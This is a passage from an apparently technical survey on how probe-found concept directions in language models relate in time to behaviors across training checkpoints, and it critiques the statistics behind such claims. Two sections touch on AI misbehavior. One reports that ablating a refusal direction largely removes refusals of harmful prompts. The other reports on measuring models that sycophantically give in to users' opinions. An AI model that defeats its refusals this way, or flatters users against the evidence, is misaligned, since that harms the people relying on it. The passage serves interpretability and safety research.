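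The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The time until the model stopped producing the deleted spellings was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behavior would take ten times as long to disappear and the representation a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the change in behavior to a consistent push from the training data and the decay of the representation to random drift in the weights. The lag between the two changes in one fine-tuning run is therefore a poor guide to the lag in a run with different settings.

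### Probes that succeed too early

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for the same kind of lag on a larger set of tasks. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. A model counted as having acquired a task at a given level when at least half of its answers were exactly right at three checkpoints in a row, which happened in 142 of the 144 cases.

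At each checkpoint of the five smaller models, a linear probe was used to predict the correct next token from the final layer's activations. Just before acquisition, the probe outscored the model on all eight tasks at all five sizes. But the probe was scored on each token, while the model's answer counted only if all of it was correct. The table shows the effect of this difference for the smallest model at medium difficulty. The last column estimates the probe's accuracy on whole answers by raising its per-token accuracy to the power of the answer's length, assuming independent errors and one token per digit.

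| Task | Model, exact answers | Probe, per token | Digits in most answers | Probe, implied exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.00 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Reversing | 0.02 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Addition | 0.43 | 0.75 | 2–3 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Multiplication | 0.44 | 0.76 | 2–3 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Modular arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1–2 | 0.62–0.79 |

The difference in scoring could explain most of the gap for addition and multiplication. The gap remains clear for copying and reversing, but the smallest model had learned both tasks by the next checkpoint, 100 steps later.

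Some of the probes could score well with little or no learning by the model. The 25-million-parameter model acquired two-digit comparison at step 100. The checkpoint before that was the untrained network, and the probe still scored 0.97 on it. Billa attributes such scores to the probe's own ability to learn a mapping from structured inputs to a few possible outputs. The answers were also spelled one letter at a time, as LESS, EQUAL or GREATER, and most letters follow from the ones before them, which probably made the probe's task easier still.

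A study of arithmetic shows how this can create a long but misleading lag between representation and behavior. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained a model to halve even numbers and to triple odd ones and add 1. The model has an encoder, which reads the number, and a decoder, which writes the answer. By step 2,000, a probe on the encoder could tell odd from even with 99.7% accuracy, but only about 38% of the model's answers were right. The model's accuracy didn't jump until around step 44,000. In the paper's first version, Gomezjurado took this as evidence that the encoder had learned the relevant structure long before the decoder could use it.

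The revised version added two baselines, the raw input digits and an encoder with random weights. Probes on both baselines perfectly predicted the number's remainder after division by 16, which also determines whether it is odd or even. The inputs were in base 8, where the last digit shows whether a number is even, so a probe can succeed on any representation that preserves the digits and their positions. Training improved probe accuracy only for targets that combine several digits. Probes for the answer's leading digit scored 0.61 on the raw digits, 0.85 on the random encoder, 0.94 on the trained encoder at step 2,000 and 0.995 at step 160,000.

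Gomezjurado also froze the encoder at several checkpoints and trained a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 0.30 with the encoder from step 2,000, 0.60 with the one from step 50,000 and 0.93 with the one from step 200,000. This experiment used only one random seed, but it suggests that the encoder still lacked much of what a decoder needs when the parity probe had already reached its maximum.

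*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes selectivity as a guard against probes that learn the task themselves. Checking selectivity would not have exposed the misleading parity result, because probes trained on random labels scored at chance, as they did for the harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 7B.

### A precursor that comes before almost everything

Besides probes, Billa tracked RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively occupies. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values, so activations spread equally over two directions score 2. For every task and model size, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On medium-difficulty addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, RankMe reached its low point before the model acquired the task in all 54 cases, which covered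 six model sizes with three random seeds each.

That rate is less informative than it looks, because the collapse happened in the same early period for every task and models usually acquire the three hard tasks later. Almost any event in the first 1,000 steps would come before a model acquired them. A better test is whether RankMe values predict which of two tasks a model acquires first. They did in 93% of comparisons between an easy and a hard task, but only at about chance level when both tasks were easy or both were hard.

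The precursor rate also depends on the definition of acquisition. If acquisition is the point where the log-probability of the correct answer has completed half of its total rise, the rate on hard tasks drops from 100% in the smallest model to 22% in the 85-million-parameter one. Billa rejects this definition because models typically get at most 15% of answers right at that point.

Other measures gave weaker signals. In the smallest model, two measures based on the curvature of the loss and the diversity of gradients also preceded all eight hard cases but fluctuated heavily, and a third preceded only three. Another measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates the complexity of the loss landscape around the current weights. Billa describes it as tracking acquisition instead of preceding it, but the evidence is inconsistent. According to a plot caption for modular arithmetic, the coefficient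 rises in step with accuracy, but according to the text, it peaks near step 400 and then declines.

### The order to expect from a real link

If a behavior relies on a direction, the direction should appear in training no later than the behavior. The behavior may follow after a lag of unknown length, because later layers may still have to learn to use the direction, or ordinary prompts may not yet activate it.

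Internal representations and the related behavior sometimes emerge at the same time. This happened with the truth direction and during pretraining on the artificial grammar, and *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) reports that models began to generalize on algorithmic tasks when structured representations emerged. But in the image generators, interventions worked thousands of steps before prompts did. Requiring simultaneous onset would mean rejecting the link between representation and behavior in such cases.

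Allowing the representation to appear before the behavior makes the test easier to pass for the wrong reasons. A probe that can compute the answer from the input will succeed at step 0, before the behavior appears, and so will probes for many unrelated concepts. The representation's earlier appearance is useful evidence only after the researcher has compared the probe with probes on an untrained network and on the raw input, and has checked that unrelated concepts don't precede the behavior just as often.

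Changes in onset across runs are more informative than the order of onsets within one run. For example, in the experiments on invented facts, the truth direction emerges later when ρ is higher. If the drop in confidence is delayed by a similar amount each time, training time alone cannot explain the match, though a shared cause such as the normalization step still could.

If the behavior clearly appears before the direction, that is evidence against a link between them, provided that the probe was able to find the direction. In the one-layer truth model, a researcher who probed only before normalization would have found no direction at any checkpoint and wrongly concluded that no linear direction accompanied the drop in confidence.

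### How far the results carry over

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two of their predictions on Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones, as one would expect if the model tracks whether its context is reliable. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The direction therefore affects behavior in this model, but testing only a finished model can't show whether the direction or the behavior appeared first during training.

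The timing seen in the small models carried over less well to Pythia-6.9B. Its recall of facts rose from 0.6% at step 1,000 to 44% at step 5,000 and 88% at the end of training. At the same checkpoints, the AUROC of a truth probe was 0.47, 0.65 and 0.83. The AUROC rose without an abrupt jump and was already rising well before recall leveled off. The researchers suspect that the phases are less distinct because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts, while their small models were trained on a fixed set from the start. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia.

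In Billa's tests on Pythia-2.8B, RankMe for a logical deduction task reached its lowest point at step 32, roughly 49,000 steps before the ability emerged. RankMe collapsed equally early on seven easier benchmarks, so the long gap mostly reflects how late the model learned the task. Luo and colleagues found better support for their result outside the artificial grammar. A small transformer trained on English and French stopped generating French within 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, and its representations of French degraded only later. Two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the same order, with behavior changing before representations, only in some cases.

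The small experiments are therefore more useful for showing the orders in which a direction and the related behavior can appear than for predicting the lag between them in a particular language model. Finding out whether directions precede behavior in full-size models requires measuring both on those models' own checkpoints.

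## Checkpoints of a single language model, from pretraining to fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts in two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to the end of training at step 143,000. Five of the concepts are word statistics, such as how common a word is and how strongly it is associated with the word before it. Four concern grammar, including a word's part of speech and its distance from the word it depends on. The other three are categories of meaning for names, nouns and verbs. At every layer and checkpoint, they trained three probes on real labels and three on random ones, and measured decodability by selectivity.

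### Concept Energy

A rising probe score doesn't show whether the concept matters for predicting the next token, which is the goal of pretraining. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Concept Energy, which uses the gradient of the prediction loss. The gradient at an activation is a vector that gives how fast the loss would change if each coordinate of the activation moved slightly. They calculate Concept Energy in five steps:

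1. Train the probe and take the directions it uses. A probe that predicts a single number uses one direction. A probe that separates C classes uses C − 1, so the probe for 16 parts of speech uses 15.
2. Run the checkpoint on 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compute the gradient g at up to eight positions in each.
3. Find the share of the gradients' squared length that lies within the probe's directions: π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖², where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions.
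4. Compare this share with chance. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions capture k/d on average, so the score is log₂[π / (k/d)].
5. Repeat the calculation for a probe trained on random labels, and subtract its score.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the gradients at two positions are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 10. The concept's direction, (1, 0), captures 8 of this, a share of 0.8. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so the direction's score is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68. If the control probe's direction is (0, 1), its share is 0.2 and its score is −1.32. Concept Energy is the difference between the two scores, which is 2. Each additional unit doubles the concept's share relative to the control's, so here the concept's share is four times as large.

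Real Concept Energy values are smaller. In Pythia-410M, the median from step 64 onward was 1.01 for word frequency (about 2 times the control's share) and 0.38 for part of speech (about 1.3 times). Concept Energy was positive in only 55% of measurements during the first 32 steps, which is close to chance, and in 87% from step 64 onward.

The calculation doesn't change the model, but it requires gradients, so logged activations alone are not enough. Wang and colleagues also warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, because the probe's directions may capture something correlated with the concept, and the loss may be sensitive to that instead.

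### How the definition of an event changes the order

The researchers expected Concept Energy to peak before decodability rose fastest. In each layer, they dated energy by its first peak that stood out enough from the dips around it, and decodability by its steepest rise. They averaged these dates over layers, giving more weight to layers with higher energy. They also tried two other ways to date energy. The table gives the number of concepts whose energy date was earlier than, the same as, or later than their decodability date.

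| Date of the energy event | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The half-area date is a poor guide to when learning begins. If energy stays fairly high until the end of training, that date comes late even when the first peak is early. Wang and colleagues reasonably chose the first peak, because their hypothesis concerns when the loss first becomes sensitive to a concept.

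But the first-peak rule favors early dates, because it always takes the earliest peak and about 45% of the layer curves have more than one. For word frequency in Pythia-410M, the first peak in the median layer comes at about a third of the step count at which decodability rises fastest, and the highest point comes at about 176 times that step count.

Noise may add to this tendency. Each word-statistic probe uses only one direction, which the researchers estimate makes random variation about four times as large as with the 15 directions for part of speech. A noisier curve is more likely to have an accidental early peak. Part of speech, by contrast, has exactly one peak in every layer of both models, and its energy coincides with decodability in Pythia-410M and comes slightly later in Pythia-1B. The general claim that energy comes first is plausible, but it depends heavily on one definition.

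### Subject-verb agreement

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict, from the activation just before the verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. They measured the model's behavior with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

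Decodability rose fastest near step 297, energy first peaked near step 357, and BLiMP accuracy, the behavioral measure, rose fastest near step 1,414. The first two are close enough to count as simultaneous, and the behavioral change followed about two checkpoints later.

Some of this lag may come from the sentences used for the probe. Each one had at least one noun between subject and verb that differed from the subject in number. A lookup table based only on the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer, probably because the nearest noun tends to have the opposite number from the verb. After the singular noun "cabinet", for example, a plural verb is likely.

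The probe reached 93% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, so by then it was detecting more than the last word. Its accuracy rose fastest earlier, which may partly reflect the model learning to distinguish singular from plural nouns, an easier task than working out which noun is the subject. The step at which the probe passed 84.7% would be a better point to compare with the behavior.

### Word frequency stays readable after the behavior changes

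Early in pretraining, a language model's predictions come to resemble overall word frequencies, with common words given high probability in any context. As the model learns to use context, its predictions move away from those frequencies. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. Predictions were closest to the word frequencies in WikiText at step 256 for Pythia-410M and step 128 for Pythia-1B, then moved away for the rest of training.

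Decodability didn't fall with them. At the last checkpoint, a linear probe on the best layer still explained about 89% of the variation in log word frequency in both models. Researchers who tested only the first few hundred steps could see the direction and the behavior rise together, but at later checkpoints they would see the direction hold steady while the behavior declined.

A model has good reason to keep representing frequency after it stops relying on frequency alone. The probability of a word in context can be split into two parts:

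log p(word | previous word) = log p(word) + PMI(word; previous word)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) adjusts for how much more or less often the two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. A model that learns this adjustment can make predictions that differ from the bare frequencies while still using the first term.

The probe and the behavior also concern different words. The probe estimates the frequency of the word the model has just read, while the divergence describes the model's predictions of the next word. Both involve frequency, but a model could need one without the other. Researchers risk this kind of mismatch whenever they pair a direction with a behavior because the two have similar names.

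### Predicting checkpoints the probe has not seen

In the studies so far, researchers had the complete curves before they compared them, which left a lot of room to find a match. With 32 layers and three ways to fit a direction, for example, there are 96 candidate curves, and the one that best follows refusal across ten checkpoints will look good partly because it is the best of 96. If the researcher instead fixes the layer, the fitting method and the predicted relationship after five checkpoints, the claim can fail on the other five. Correctly predicting unseen checkpoints is therefore stronger evidence than an equally close fit to checkpoints used to choose the curve.

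Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, tested whether a probe keeps working on later checkpoints. They wanted a way to monitor training that takes less computation than running full benchmarks. Their probe uses the model's activations on a question, before the model writes anything, to estimate the chance of a correct answer. They trained the probe on one checkpoint, using the share of correct answers among eight attempts at each question, then applied it unchanged to later checkpoints. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

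A probe trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last pretraining checkpoint. For Apertus 8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.781 there and 0.743 at the last checkpoint, step 2,627,000. A newly trained probe scored 0.786 at that last checkpoint. In Olmo 3 32B, a probe trained at step 100,000 scored 0.747 at step 656,000.

Each of these probes is a small transformer that receives the main model's activations layer by layer and combines them with its own state, not a concept direction. Linear probes scored only 0.581 on the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint that provided their training data. Liu and colleagues also tried a probe that adds small trained changes to the main model's own weights. It transferred badly, with its score falling from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the last checkpoint.

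The AUROC in these tests measures how well a probe ranks questions within one checkpoint, not how checkpoints differ. Hard questions mostly stay hard from one checkpoint to the next, so a probe that has learned to recognize them will keep ranking questions well even if it detects nothing about how the model has changed. Liu and colleagues' baselines don't include a classifier that sees only the text of the question or one that sees only the activations of an unrelated model, either of which would show how much of the score comes from difficulty.

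Their other results suggest that a probe's ranking of questions stays accurate for longer than its predicted scores do. In Apertus, the mean squared error of the early probe grew from 0.080 at step 400,000 to 0.138 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.109 for a new probe. They also added random noise to the weights of an Olmo 3 checkpoint. At the stronger noise level, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the probe's predicted average fell from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the actual drop. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760.

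A convincing forecast from a concept direction would predict how often the behavior occurs at later checkpoints more accurately than extrapolating the behavior's past trend. If refusal has been rising by two percentage points per checkpoint, one can predict another two-point rise without knowing anything about a harm direction. Correctly predicting that the rise will stop or reverse would be much better evidence.

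### Fine-tuning improves Baichuan's spoken answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with far less training than pretraining, so it is a good stage to look for directions and behaviors that change separately. In *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in Baichuan, a family of Chinese-English models. They compared two ways of getting an answer to a four-option multiple-choice question.

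To get an internal answer, they gave the model the question with one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token to find a direction, then used known answers to determine which end of it meant "correct". The option farthest toward that end counted as the internal answer. They repeated this in every layer and reported the highest accuracy, which makes the result somewhat too favorable. For the written answer, they gave the model all four options and scored the text it produced.

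Internal accuracy started near the chance level of 25%. It leveled off after about 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 trillion in the 33-billion-parameter one. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger model's checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens on example answers, in four passes of a million tokens each. Reinforcement learning based on human preferences followed.

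On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, internal accuracy was 77% both after the second pass and after reinforcement learning, while spoken accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, internal accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, while spoken accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. On HalluQA, a set of Chinese questions designed to provoke false answers, a trained linear classifier's accuracy stayed at 87 to 88%, while spoken accuracy rose from 49% to 56%.

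Part of the improvement in generated answers probably came from better formatting. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes responded to a quiz question with more quiz questions. Yan and colleagues also generated answers at a temperature of 1.2, which makes word choice more random and can produce a wrong answer even when the correct one is more likely. When they instead scored pretraining checkpoints by the probability of each option, the curve was similar in shape to the internal one, although a gap remained.

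They suggest that changes in the output matrix also helped. To isolate the matrix's effect, they passed the same averaged activations through the output matrices of different checkpoints. The resulting predictions changed more per million training tokens during fine-tuning than late in pretraining. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a change in the output matrix can make the information readable from a model's activations differ from what the model outputs, but it doesn't show that the change made Baichuan's answers more accurate.

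Yan and colleagues also argue that internal accuracy sets an upper limit on spoken accuracy. As evidence, they report that spoken accuracy reached the internal level when they sampled eight answers per question and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. But this is weak evidence for a limit, because random guessing among four options would succeed at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time.

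### Agreement on the same questions

To test for a link between internal and spoken answers, Yan and colleagues counted how often both were right or both were wrong. If internal accuracy is a, spoken accuracy is b and the two are independent, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, internal accuracy was 79.4% and spoken accuracy was 68.7% after the second pass of fine-tuning. If the internal and spoken answers were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 61.0% of the questions, but this happened on 72.3% of the 3,451 questions. The difference is about 13 standard errors, too large to be luck, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the two capabilities are significantly correlated.

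Shared difficulty can explain it, though. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that within each half, the internal and spoken answers are unrelated.

| Questions | Internal accuracy | Spoken accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Hard half | 60% | 39% | 48% |
| All | 79% | 68.5% | 72% |

Overall agreement is 72%, the same as in the real data, while the formula for independent answers predicts 61% from the combined accuracies. Two separate models, or two students taking the same exam, would also agree more often than the formula predicts. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the answers are completely unrelated, which was never very likely.

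A stronger test would compare Baichuan's spoken answers with the internal answers of another model of similar accuracy. If Baichuan's own internal answers matched its spoken answers no better than the other model's did, question difficulty would be enough to explain the match. Another test would check whether Baichuan's spoken and internal answers are the same when both are wrong. This also needs a comparison with another model, because almost all models tend to choose certain wrong options.

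Yan and colleagues also note that agreement increased during fine-tuning, and take this as a sign that spoken answers were coming to match internal ones. But higher spoken accuracy alone would raise agreement somewhat. On RACE, agreement rose by 1.0 percentage point between the second and third passes, less than the 2.4 points expected if spoken and internal answers were independent. Across the five datasets, the gap between actual agreement and the level expected under independence grew in three and shrank in two.

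Even a better test of this kind would show only whether internal and spoken answers match across questions at one checkpoint, not whether internal and spoken accuracy rise together across checkpoints. Internal accuracy barely changed across the fine-tuning checkpoints, so it cannot account for the rise in spoken accuracy.

### Truthfulness and refusal directions after fine-tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared concept directions before and after fine-tuning. Their main example was three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the developer's Instruct version, and a version fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public collection of example conversations. The Instruct and Tulu versions were fine-tuned separately from the base model, so the three don't form a single sequence of checkpoints.

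They fitted a difference-of-means truthfulness direction in each model, and the three directions were very similar. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations with 81 to 99% accuracy. Its accuracy on each set was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of a probe built from the Instruct model's own direction.

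The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues added it to the Instruct model's activations on false statements and subtracted it on true ones to reverse the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers. They measured the effect as a fraction of the largest possible change in the difference between the two answers' probabilities. The effect was 0.66 to 0.90 with the base direction and 0.62 to 0.88 with the Instruct model's own. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

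They used the same method to fit refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts. The base model's direction had low cosine similarity with those of both fine-tuned versions. They then removed a direction while the model processed harmful prompts, or added it while the model processed harmless ones, and counted responses that began with phrases such as "I can't".

| Model | Intervention | Refusals without it | With the model's own direction | With the base direction |
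|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Remove, harmful prompts | 21% | 17% | – |
| Base | Add, harmless prompts | 1% | 59% | – |
| Tulu | Remove, harmful prompts | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Tulu | Add, harmless prompts | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | Remove, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Instruct | Add, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on Instruct, but adding it made the Tulu version refuse most harmless prompts. The Tulu direction had a much larger effect on Instruct. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 98%. So the two separate rounds of fine-tuning produced refusal directions that were partly interchangeable and differed from the base model's.

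One likely reason is that the base model rarely refuses, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts mostly reflects their content. In a fine-tuned model, it can also reflect that the model is about to refuse. The selection method may have contributed too. The researchers chose the most effective layer and token position for each model, and directions can differ simply because they come from different layers.

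Du and colleagues didn't test whether the base refusal direction can still classify prompts in the Instruct model. In Olmo 3, harmfulness directions from the later part of pretraining still classified prompts after fine-tuning. A monitor built on the base model might therefore keep detecting harmful prompts even when its direction no longer controls refusal.

### What a mismatch in timing leaves open

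When a direction is present well before a behavior, or stays the same while the behavior changes, the behavior may need both the direction and something the model initially lacks, such as practice in answering in the requested format, or it may not depend on the direction at all. Either possibility would explain why Yan and colleagues found that Baichuan's internal accuracy stayed steady while the accuracy of its stated answers rose.

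Word frequency remained readable while the models' predictions moved away from bare frequencies, so a readable frequency direction isn't enough to produce frequency-like predictions. The direction could still have been necessary for such predictions earlier in training.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned only the Baichuan checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning several pretraining checkpoints on the same data would be more informative. If the answers the model outputs depend on its internal ones, checkpoints with low internal accuracy should also have low output accuracy after fine-tuning. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because earlier checkpoints are worse at most other things too.

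A direction can also affect behavior without changing. Du and colleagues' truthfulness direction was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, yet adding or subtracting it strongly changed the true-or-false answers of both the base and fine-tuned models. A co-variation test would probably have found nothing, because the direction's strength or orientation would have varied too little to compare with any change in behavior.

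## Why unrelated measures rise together during training, and how to correct for it

Many measures rise during training, so a high correlation across checkpoints between a concept direction and a behavior is weak evidence that the two are linked. Statisticians have studied this problem in social and economic data for a century. Several of their corrections also work on checkpoints, though each has limits.

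### Correlations between unrelated series

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. The usual significance test treats the 46 years as independent observations. If the true correlation were zero, the standard error would be 1/√46, or 0.147, so the observed value is 6.45 standard errors from zero. By this test, the odds against such a coincidence are many millions to one.

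The test fails because each year's value stays close to the previous year's. Yule rejected the common influence of time as an explanation for such correlations, because time itself causes nothing. He thought they were flukes that would disappear in a much longer record. He illustrated this with two sine waves of the same period, one a quarter of a period behind the other. Their correlation over a whole period is zero. Over a very short stretch, both are nearly straight lines, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. A training run resembles one of these short stretches, because many measures move in the same direction for most of it.

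Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks to measure how often the usual test falsely finds a relationship. Each walk had 50 values, and each value was the previous one plus an independent random step. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5 of 100 unrelated pairs, but it did so in 76 of 100. When they tested the changes from one value to the next, it did so in only 8 of 100. With five unrelated walks as predictors instead of one, the test on the original values found a relationship in 96 of 100 cases.

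Saving more checkpoints or using another correlation coefficient doesn't solve the problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) examines Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which use only the order of the values. For two long, independent random walks, these coefficients vary around zero with standard deviations of about 0.47 and 0.33, however many values the walks contain. With 2,000 values, the standard tests count absolute values above 0.044 for Spearman's and 0.029 for Kendall's as significant, so they reject independence for most unrelated pairs.

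The companion paper *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) covers distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. It averaged about 0.5 for unrelated walks of every length from 50 to 5,000 values. Researchers often shuffle one of the series to estimate how large a correlation could arise by chance, but that fails here too, because shuffling breaks the dependence between successive values that makes large correlations common.

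### Two curves that level off

Training curves are often smoother than random walks. Suppose the strength of a direction, a, and the rate of a behavior, b, follow these formulas:

a = 1 − exp(−t/3)

b = 1 − exp(−t/5)

Both start at 0 and level off at 1, and neither formula refers to the other. The table gives their values at six checkpoints.

| t | a | b | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
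| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.181 | 0.283 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.736 | 0.551 | 0.250 | 0.221 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.798 | 0.194 | 0.247 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.065 | 0.161 |

The levels of a and b correlate at 0.98, but their changes between checkpoints correlate at only 0.31. The low value comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, so it doesn't show that differencing (comparing changes instead of levels) removed the shared trend. The later intervals are longer, which makes the later changes larger and partly hides the slowdown in both curves. Dividing each change by the length of its interval gives rates that correlate at 0.99. With a checkpoint at every whole number from 0 to 16, the changes correlate at 0.98 without this division.

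Differencing removes a straight-line trend, because a straight line changes by the same amount over equal intervals. But when two curves level off, their changes shrink together, so the differenced series still share a trend.

Subtracting a fitted trend from each series has a similar weakness. If the researcher subtracts a straight line in t from the six points, the correlation between the remainders of a and b is 0.99. With a straight line in log(1 + t), it is about 0.33. Neither correlation is evidence about a link between a and b, because both curves depend only on t, and a perfect correction would leave nothing to correlate.

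### What else changes during training

A developmental confound is anything else that changes with training and could change both the direction and the behavior. Falling prediction loss is the most general one, since a model that predicts text better usually improves at many other things. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (Wu and Summa, 2026) treats gradient size, confidence and several other internal measures as indicators of one hidden variable, the state of training. In 25 image classifiers, final-layer gradient size had an average correlation of −0.845 with accuracy.

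They call their experiments illustrative and want to use the correlation to choose good checkpoints without validation data. But the correlation is a warning for co-variation tests, because gradient size follows accuracy about as closely as one might hope a concept direction would follow its behavior, even though gradient size doesn't represent any particular concept.

Developers also typically raise the learning rate at the start of training and then lower it. Lowering it makes the updates smaller and can steady many measures at once. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposed a score for how sensitive a checkpoint is to small perturbations and compared it with the measured response at ten checkpoints of one run. The score had a correlation of 0.640 with the response, compared with 0.984 for the learning rate alone and 0.979 for the size of the updates. A study of a concept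 direction should check whether the learning rate predicts the behavior as well as the direction does.

Changes in the training data can make many measures jump together. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. They used 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model. Each checkpoint received a short moral account and a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", which the researchers had written as if the model had given it. The user then either stated an opposing opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. One of their measures is

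capitulation = P(changed verdict after an opposing opinion) − P(changed verdict after a neutral remark)

averaged over both planted verdicts. The subtraction matters a lot. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict about 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

Capitulation in this model then rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, the stage in which its developers added instruction data (examples of requests and responses). Any direction that this data strengthens, such as one for chat format, could rise at the same time.

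Other lineages had different timing. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in at its first measured checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Apertus 8B scored 0.10 at the end of pretraining and 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Its pretraining data included some instruction-style text, so the presence of such text alone doesn't explain when the behavior begins.

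This variety helps a co-variation test, because a direction behind sycophancy should strengthen during mid-training in OLMo and during fine-tuning in Apertus. The test would rule out many directions that simply grow with training, but a chat-format direction might still pass.

Average scores can also hide differences in which prompts make models give in to pressure. Huang and Cai measured how much each model gave in on each of 240 moral accounts and tried to predict this pattern from other checkpoints. After they accounted for how a checkpoint answered without pressure, the preference-training checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the released model's pattern, while a sibling trained from the same base model removed only 19%. A concept direction could therefore match average sycophancy in both siblings and still fail to predict which accounts either one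 gives in on.

Activations also added information about this pattern. Some error remained after accounting for the unpressured answers. The earlier checkpoint's behavior explained part of that error, and a linear readout of the activations reduced it by up to a further 26 percentage points. With shuffled labels, the gain was at most 2 points. Because this comparison is across questions, the general upward trend during training cannot produce the result.

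### Models learn many tasks in a similar order

When a direction appears before a behavior in one model, finding the same order in a second model is weaker confirmation than it seems, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* shows. The researchers tested 91 tasks, including copying, translation and logical reasoning, over roughly the first trillion training tokens. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

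Ten models reached the score threshold on the tasks in similar orders. The rank correlations across the 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic came late. The orders agreed substantially less when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score, because a weak model can reach that fraction while still doing badly.

If onsets are roughly normally distributed and have no ties, a rank correlation of 0.81 means that two randomly chosen tasks appear in the same order in both models about 81% of the time. If a real link guaranteed that the direction appears before the behavior, seeing the same order in a second model would multiply the odds of a link by at most 1/0.81, or about 1.2. This estimate is rough because the 0.81 describes tasks, and the order of directions and behaviors could be more or less consistent across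 models.

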